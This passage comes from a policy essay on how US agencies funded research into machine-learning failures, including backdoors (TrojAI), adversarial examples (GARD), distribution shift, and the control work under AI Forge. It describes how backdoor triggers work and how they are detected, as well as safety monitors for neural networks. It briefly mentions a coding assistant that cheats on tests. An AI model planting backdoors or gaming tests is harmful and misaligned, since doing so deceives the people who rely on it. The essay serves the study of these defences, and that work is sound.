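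The survey is still good evidence that many organisations were unprepared. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Some security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already protected because large companies had published it.

The team deliberately excluded reward hacking, distribution shift and other failures without an attacker. The survey therefore can't show whether organisations were better prepared for natural changes such as snow than for attacks such as painted roofs, or whether security deserved a larger share of the money than other problems. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) slightly changes the survey's meaning by citing it as showing that most engineers and incident responders lacked the skills, rather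 than the tools, to secure these systems. That reading supports spending on training rather than on the research needed to develop missing tools.

### Programmes with an attacker

IARPA posted a draft call for its TrojAI programme on 7 December 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA*. The programme concerned hidden backdoors, such as one that makes a vehicle detector miss a truck when an orange square is present. IARPA's *TrojAI* gives a military example, a model that tells soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

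IARPA considered the large public datasets behind modern AI "impractical to secure or monitor", so it asked researchers to inspect finished models. The Pentagon's auditors, by contrast, examined the passwords and locks protecting data in 2020. The IARPA research began that same year and expanded in 2022 to include removing backdoors. Testers gave the research teams clean and poisoned models and scored how well each team's software told them apart. The tests began with image classifiers and later included language models, game-playing agents and software that detects malicious files.

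*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods of detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the tester had other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. For the vehicle finder, a program would search for a small pattern that changes "vehicle" to "no vehicle" in many photographs. Trigger inversion takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

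Neither method solved the problem. Detectors often overfitted to one round of tests and did worse elsewhere, and techniques that worked on images often failed on language. The teams could weaken a backdoor but could not be sure they had removed it without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues judged that the traditional detection methods were obsolete for large language models and needed too much computation. The programme did not evaluate models with more than seven billion parameters.

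IARPA funded the programme to find sabotage, but the research also produced methods for finding ordinary flaws. Models that nobody had tampered with sometimes behaved as if they had a backdoor, because they had learned a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. Similarly, a vehicle detector trained only on pictures of roads might overlook a truck in a field, and an enemy who noticed this could avoid detection by parking in fields.

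Four days after the TrojAI draft, IARPA posted a call for SAILS, a programme on attacks that reveal private training data. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* named model inversion and membership inference. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. IARPA planned the work for November 2019 to December 2021.

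DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in February 2019. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) began its case for the programme with altered stop signs that a model read as 45 mph speed limits. Existing defences stopped some attacks but failed against others, so DARPA wanted broader defences, a theory to support them and a better way to test them. DARPA's programme description called the field "increasingly pessimistic" about defence, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019).

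GARD's clearest results are tools for other researchers. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists a testbed called Armory, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes, and an existing software library for attacking and defending models, which GARD improved. By March 2024 DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A DARPA official called the defences "state-of-the-art", but they could still be weak, since even the best image classifiers fail under many attacks.

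Some of GARD's funding figures are public. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. One team received $3.1 million, according to its university's announcement, *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* (UMIACS). DARPA continued research on attacks after GARD by starting SABER, a programme to build a red team for AI used on the battlefield.

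### Programmes without one

DARPA had begun funding work on accidents earlier. In August 2017 it announced Assured Autonomy, a program to help learning systems such as driverless vehicles "better manage variations in the environment" and behave more predictably (DARPA 2017). In slides for prospective researchers, DARPA wrote that engineers could assure the safety of an electronic brake that a driver operates, but not of an automatic brake that relies on a camera and a trained neural network. This difficulty exists even when nobody attacks the car.

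Darren Cofer and colleagues described one result in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020). They added monitors and a simpler safety system that could take over from a neural network steering an aircraft along a taxiway, and demonstrated that the aircraft stayed safe even when the network had defects. This kind of arrangement does not make the network more robust. It also depends on having a safe alternative, such as stopping. An aircraft on the ground can stop, but a vehicle finder that misses a truck without signaling an error may have no safe alternative.

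In March 2019, a month after announcing GARD, DARPA issued *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, a call for systems that could handle situations unlike those they had trained on. Researchers tested such systems in games whose rules changed without warning. In 2022 DARPA followed with Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which combined neural networks with explicit logical reasoning to make their behaviour easier to assure.

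The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, started the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023. It planned to spend about $20 million over two years and announced $10.9 million for a first group of projects that October. Part of the money came from two private philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. NSF asked for systems robust to extreme events and for ways to notice unsafe behaviour after deployment, but did not mention attackers in its summary.

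NSF also required researchers to specify their safety guarantees clearly and give rigorous evidence that a system met them. The convoy program could pass this kind of verification even while Camp B received nothing. The call also invited methods for inspecting what a model had learned, which left room for research on wrong goals, but it did not make the choice of goal a separate research problem.

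| Programme | Funder and start of funding call | Failure addressed | Attacker in the problem statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA, August 2017 | Changes in surroundings; unpredictable behaviour | No |
| TrojAI | IARPA, December 2018 (draft) | Hidden backdoors | Yes |
| SAILS | IARPA, December 2018 | Leaks of training data | Yes |
| GARD | DARPA, February 2019 | Adversarial examples and other deception | Yes |
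| SAIL-ON | DARPA, March 2019 | Unfamiliar situations | No |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, 2023 | Extreme events and unexpected behaviour | No |

Three of the six programmes studied failures caused by an attacker, and the other three studied accidents. This count does not reflect the programmes' relative size, and it leaves out grants that agencies made through general research programmes. Accidents therefore had their own research programmes, even though official summaries used vaguer names for them.

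### Why the budgets cannot be divided by failure

The federal government's published totals don't show how much it spent on research into distribution shift, adversarial examples, poisoned data or wrong goals. NITRD, the federal computing-research programme, publishes yearly totals for AI research from fiscal year 2019, and advocates of more funding rely on them, as SCSP (2024) did in a white paper. These totals are organised by agency and broad research area. Two agencies could file the same study of adversarial examples in different areas, one under AI and the other under cybersecurity and privacy, and neither area has a line for distribution shift.

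Spending on reliability is hard to trace in defence budgets because they group research by organisation and by how close it is to use, from basic science to finished equipment. Some programmes have their own line, which is why GARD's $10 million is public, but most work on reliability happens inside larger projects. If the Army pays a contractor to build a system that finds vehicles, the contract covers winter photographs and second opinions on labels, and nobody reports that spending as research on distribution shift or data hygiene.

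Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in 2024 that about 70 percent of the agency's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some way, and that it was "really difficult to sum up" what the agency was doing. DARPA has also put the total for its AI Next campaign since 2018 at more than $2 billion. That total covers many purposes, so GARD's one-year request as a percentage of it would be meaningless.

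Margarita Konaev and Husanjot Chahal of CSET searched budget documents and reported in 2021 that only 18 of 789 pieces of military research related to autonomy, and 11 of 287 related to AI, mentioned "trust". They took this as a sign that the Pentagon was neglecting the subject. The result is suggestive, but a project can test a drone in snow without using the word "trust", and an official can add the word to a description without changing the research. A search for "robust" would find too much, including work on weather, work on attackers and any proposal that promised a "robust" programme of study.

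Even with complete accounts, the amounts spent on attacks and on weather would depend on how shared work is counted. Suppose a $10 million project on the vehicle finder spends $4 million on winter photographs, $3 million on training against painted patches and $3 million on a second sensor that helps with both. Spending on attacks is $3 million without the sensor and $6 million with it, while spending on weather is $4 million or $7 million. Counting the sensor in both categories brings the total to $13 million, more than the project cost. TrojAI's accidental discovery raises the same difficulty, since part of what IARPA paid for turned out to concern flaws that nobody had planted.

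The available records cannot show what percentage of research money went to each failure. An agency could calculate this in future by asking project managers to report every failure their work addresses, with shared costs listed separately. That would take staff time, and managers would have an incentive to mention whichever failure was popular that year.

### Did a name bring money?

A clear official name was neither enough to attract a programme nor necessary for one. The national research plans of 2016 and 2019 listed "goal misspecification" among the main reasons why AI is hard to make safe, yet none of the six programmes made specification failure its central problem. Individual researchers may have studied it with general grants, and NSF's 2023 call allowed for it. Official documents named distribution shift much less clearly, usually with words such as "unexpected" or "brittle", but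 DARPA funded work on it from 2017.

Attacks provide the strongest case that wording influenced funding, because they had both clear names and dedicated programmes. The 2016 plan described adversarial machine learning more than two years before IARPA and DARPA issued their calls, and Matheny connects the plan with IARPA. But the Pentagon's 2019 strategy summary is unlikely to have prompted DARPA's call. Slides by DARPA (2018) already listed "adversarial AI" among planned research in October 2018, and the agency dated its formal call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), 12 February 2019, the day the Pentagon released the summary. Officials who drafted the unpublished strategy in 2018 may have talked to DARPA, and either could have influenced the other.

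Research fashion explains the timing better. In its account of GARD, DARPA referred to a "rapidly proliferating field" with dozens of attacks and defences. A programme manager needs a problem that enough researchers can work on, and by 2018 attacks on image classifiers were clearly one. Researchers had also produced striking demonstrations, such as the altered stop sign, that an official could understand without mathematics.

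Attacks are also easy to turn into a contest. TrojAI's testers knew which models they had poisoned, so they could score every detector and publish a ranking. A contest about wrong goals would first need agreement on the right goal, and a programme manager who must show measurable progress might reasonably choose an easier subject. This explanation is a guess, because no document shows that anyone rejected a programme on wrong goals for this reason.

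An agency's mission also affects what it funds. Defence and intelligence organisations exist largely because of adversaries, while NSF can fund safety research without assuming an adversary. But mission explains only part of the pattern, because DARPA funded both kinds of work. Private donors also had some influence. Open Philanthropy had supported research on the risks of advanced AI for years before it joined NSF's programme, and its interest is at least as plausible a cause as the wording of any federal strategy.

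Companies showed little concern about some of the failures that the government paid to study. The Microsoft team asked organisations which attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, the most common answer, and six chose theft of a model. Only two chose digital adversarial examples, and none chose attacks on physical objects, which the interviewers suggested was because the organisations had no cars or drones. Demand from such companies cannot explain why GARD studied printed patches, and if anything, the lack of demand gave the government a reason to fund that work.

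The NSCAI's own funding target is another reason not to overestimate the influence of official statements, even specific ones. According to CSIS, the commission wanted non-defence spending on AI research to double every year and reach $16 billion by fiscal year 2025. Congress did not provide the money, and actual spending was about a fifth of the target.

### The Action Plan and AI Forge

In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*. It directed DARPA to work with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates advanced AI, on a programme covering interpretability (the study of why a model behaves as it does), control and adversarial robustness. The plan also called for the next national research plan to prioritise all three, and for a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

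DARPA and its two partners created AI Forge to carry out the Action Plan's instruction. DARPA's *AI Forge* (June 2026), a guide for university researchers, quotes that instruction and uses its three subjects as the programme's three divisions. None of the earlier programmes has such a direct link to an official text. DARPA arranged the research to follow the Plan's wording, and probably would not have created the programme without it.

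The Action Plan's sentence did not specify every research problem. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who helped choose the detailed problems. Under "control", the guide lists goal misspecification and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns something that works in training but fails in a new situation. The Action Plan's sentence contains neither term, but the broad heading allowed research on wrong goals to enter a defence programme.

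"Adversarial robustness" is narrower and clearer than the Pentagon's 2019 term "robust", because it refers only to deliberate attack. Its aims include limiting the harm from undetected poisoned data and distinguishing ordinary distribution shift from data that an enemy has planted. Ordinary shift also appears under "control", which includes systems that should recognise unfamiliar conditions and ask for help. The programme therefore covers the vehicle finder's trouble with snow under "control", a heading that few people would associate with weather.

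DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that these problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies leave them "underfunded and under-explored". The argument is strong for military needs, such as keeping secrets of different classification levels apart, but weaker for the general problem of systems that pursue wrong goals. A company loses customers if its programming assistant cheats on tests, and such faults can lead it to abandon a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies will probably pay to fix faults their customers notice, but they have less reason to pay for evidence that would satisfy a military certifying officer, or to publish what they learn.

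According to the guide, university teams will get access to very large models and the computing power to study them. The guide gives no total budget or breakdown of funding across the three subjects. NSF separately awarded the National Academies $250,000 for a workshop and paper on securing AI, according to NSF's *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*. That sum is public because it belongs to a single award. AI Forge is to fund a series of short projects, so the amount for each may also become public. The guide's numbered list of problems would let an analyst sort the projects by failure more easily than under any earlier federal programme.
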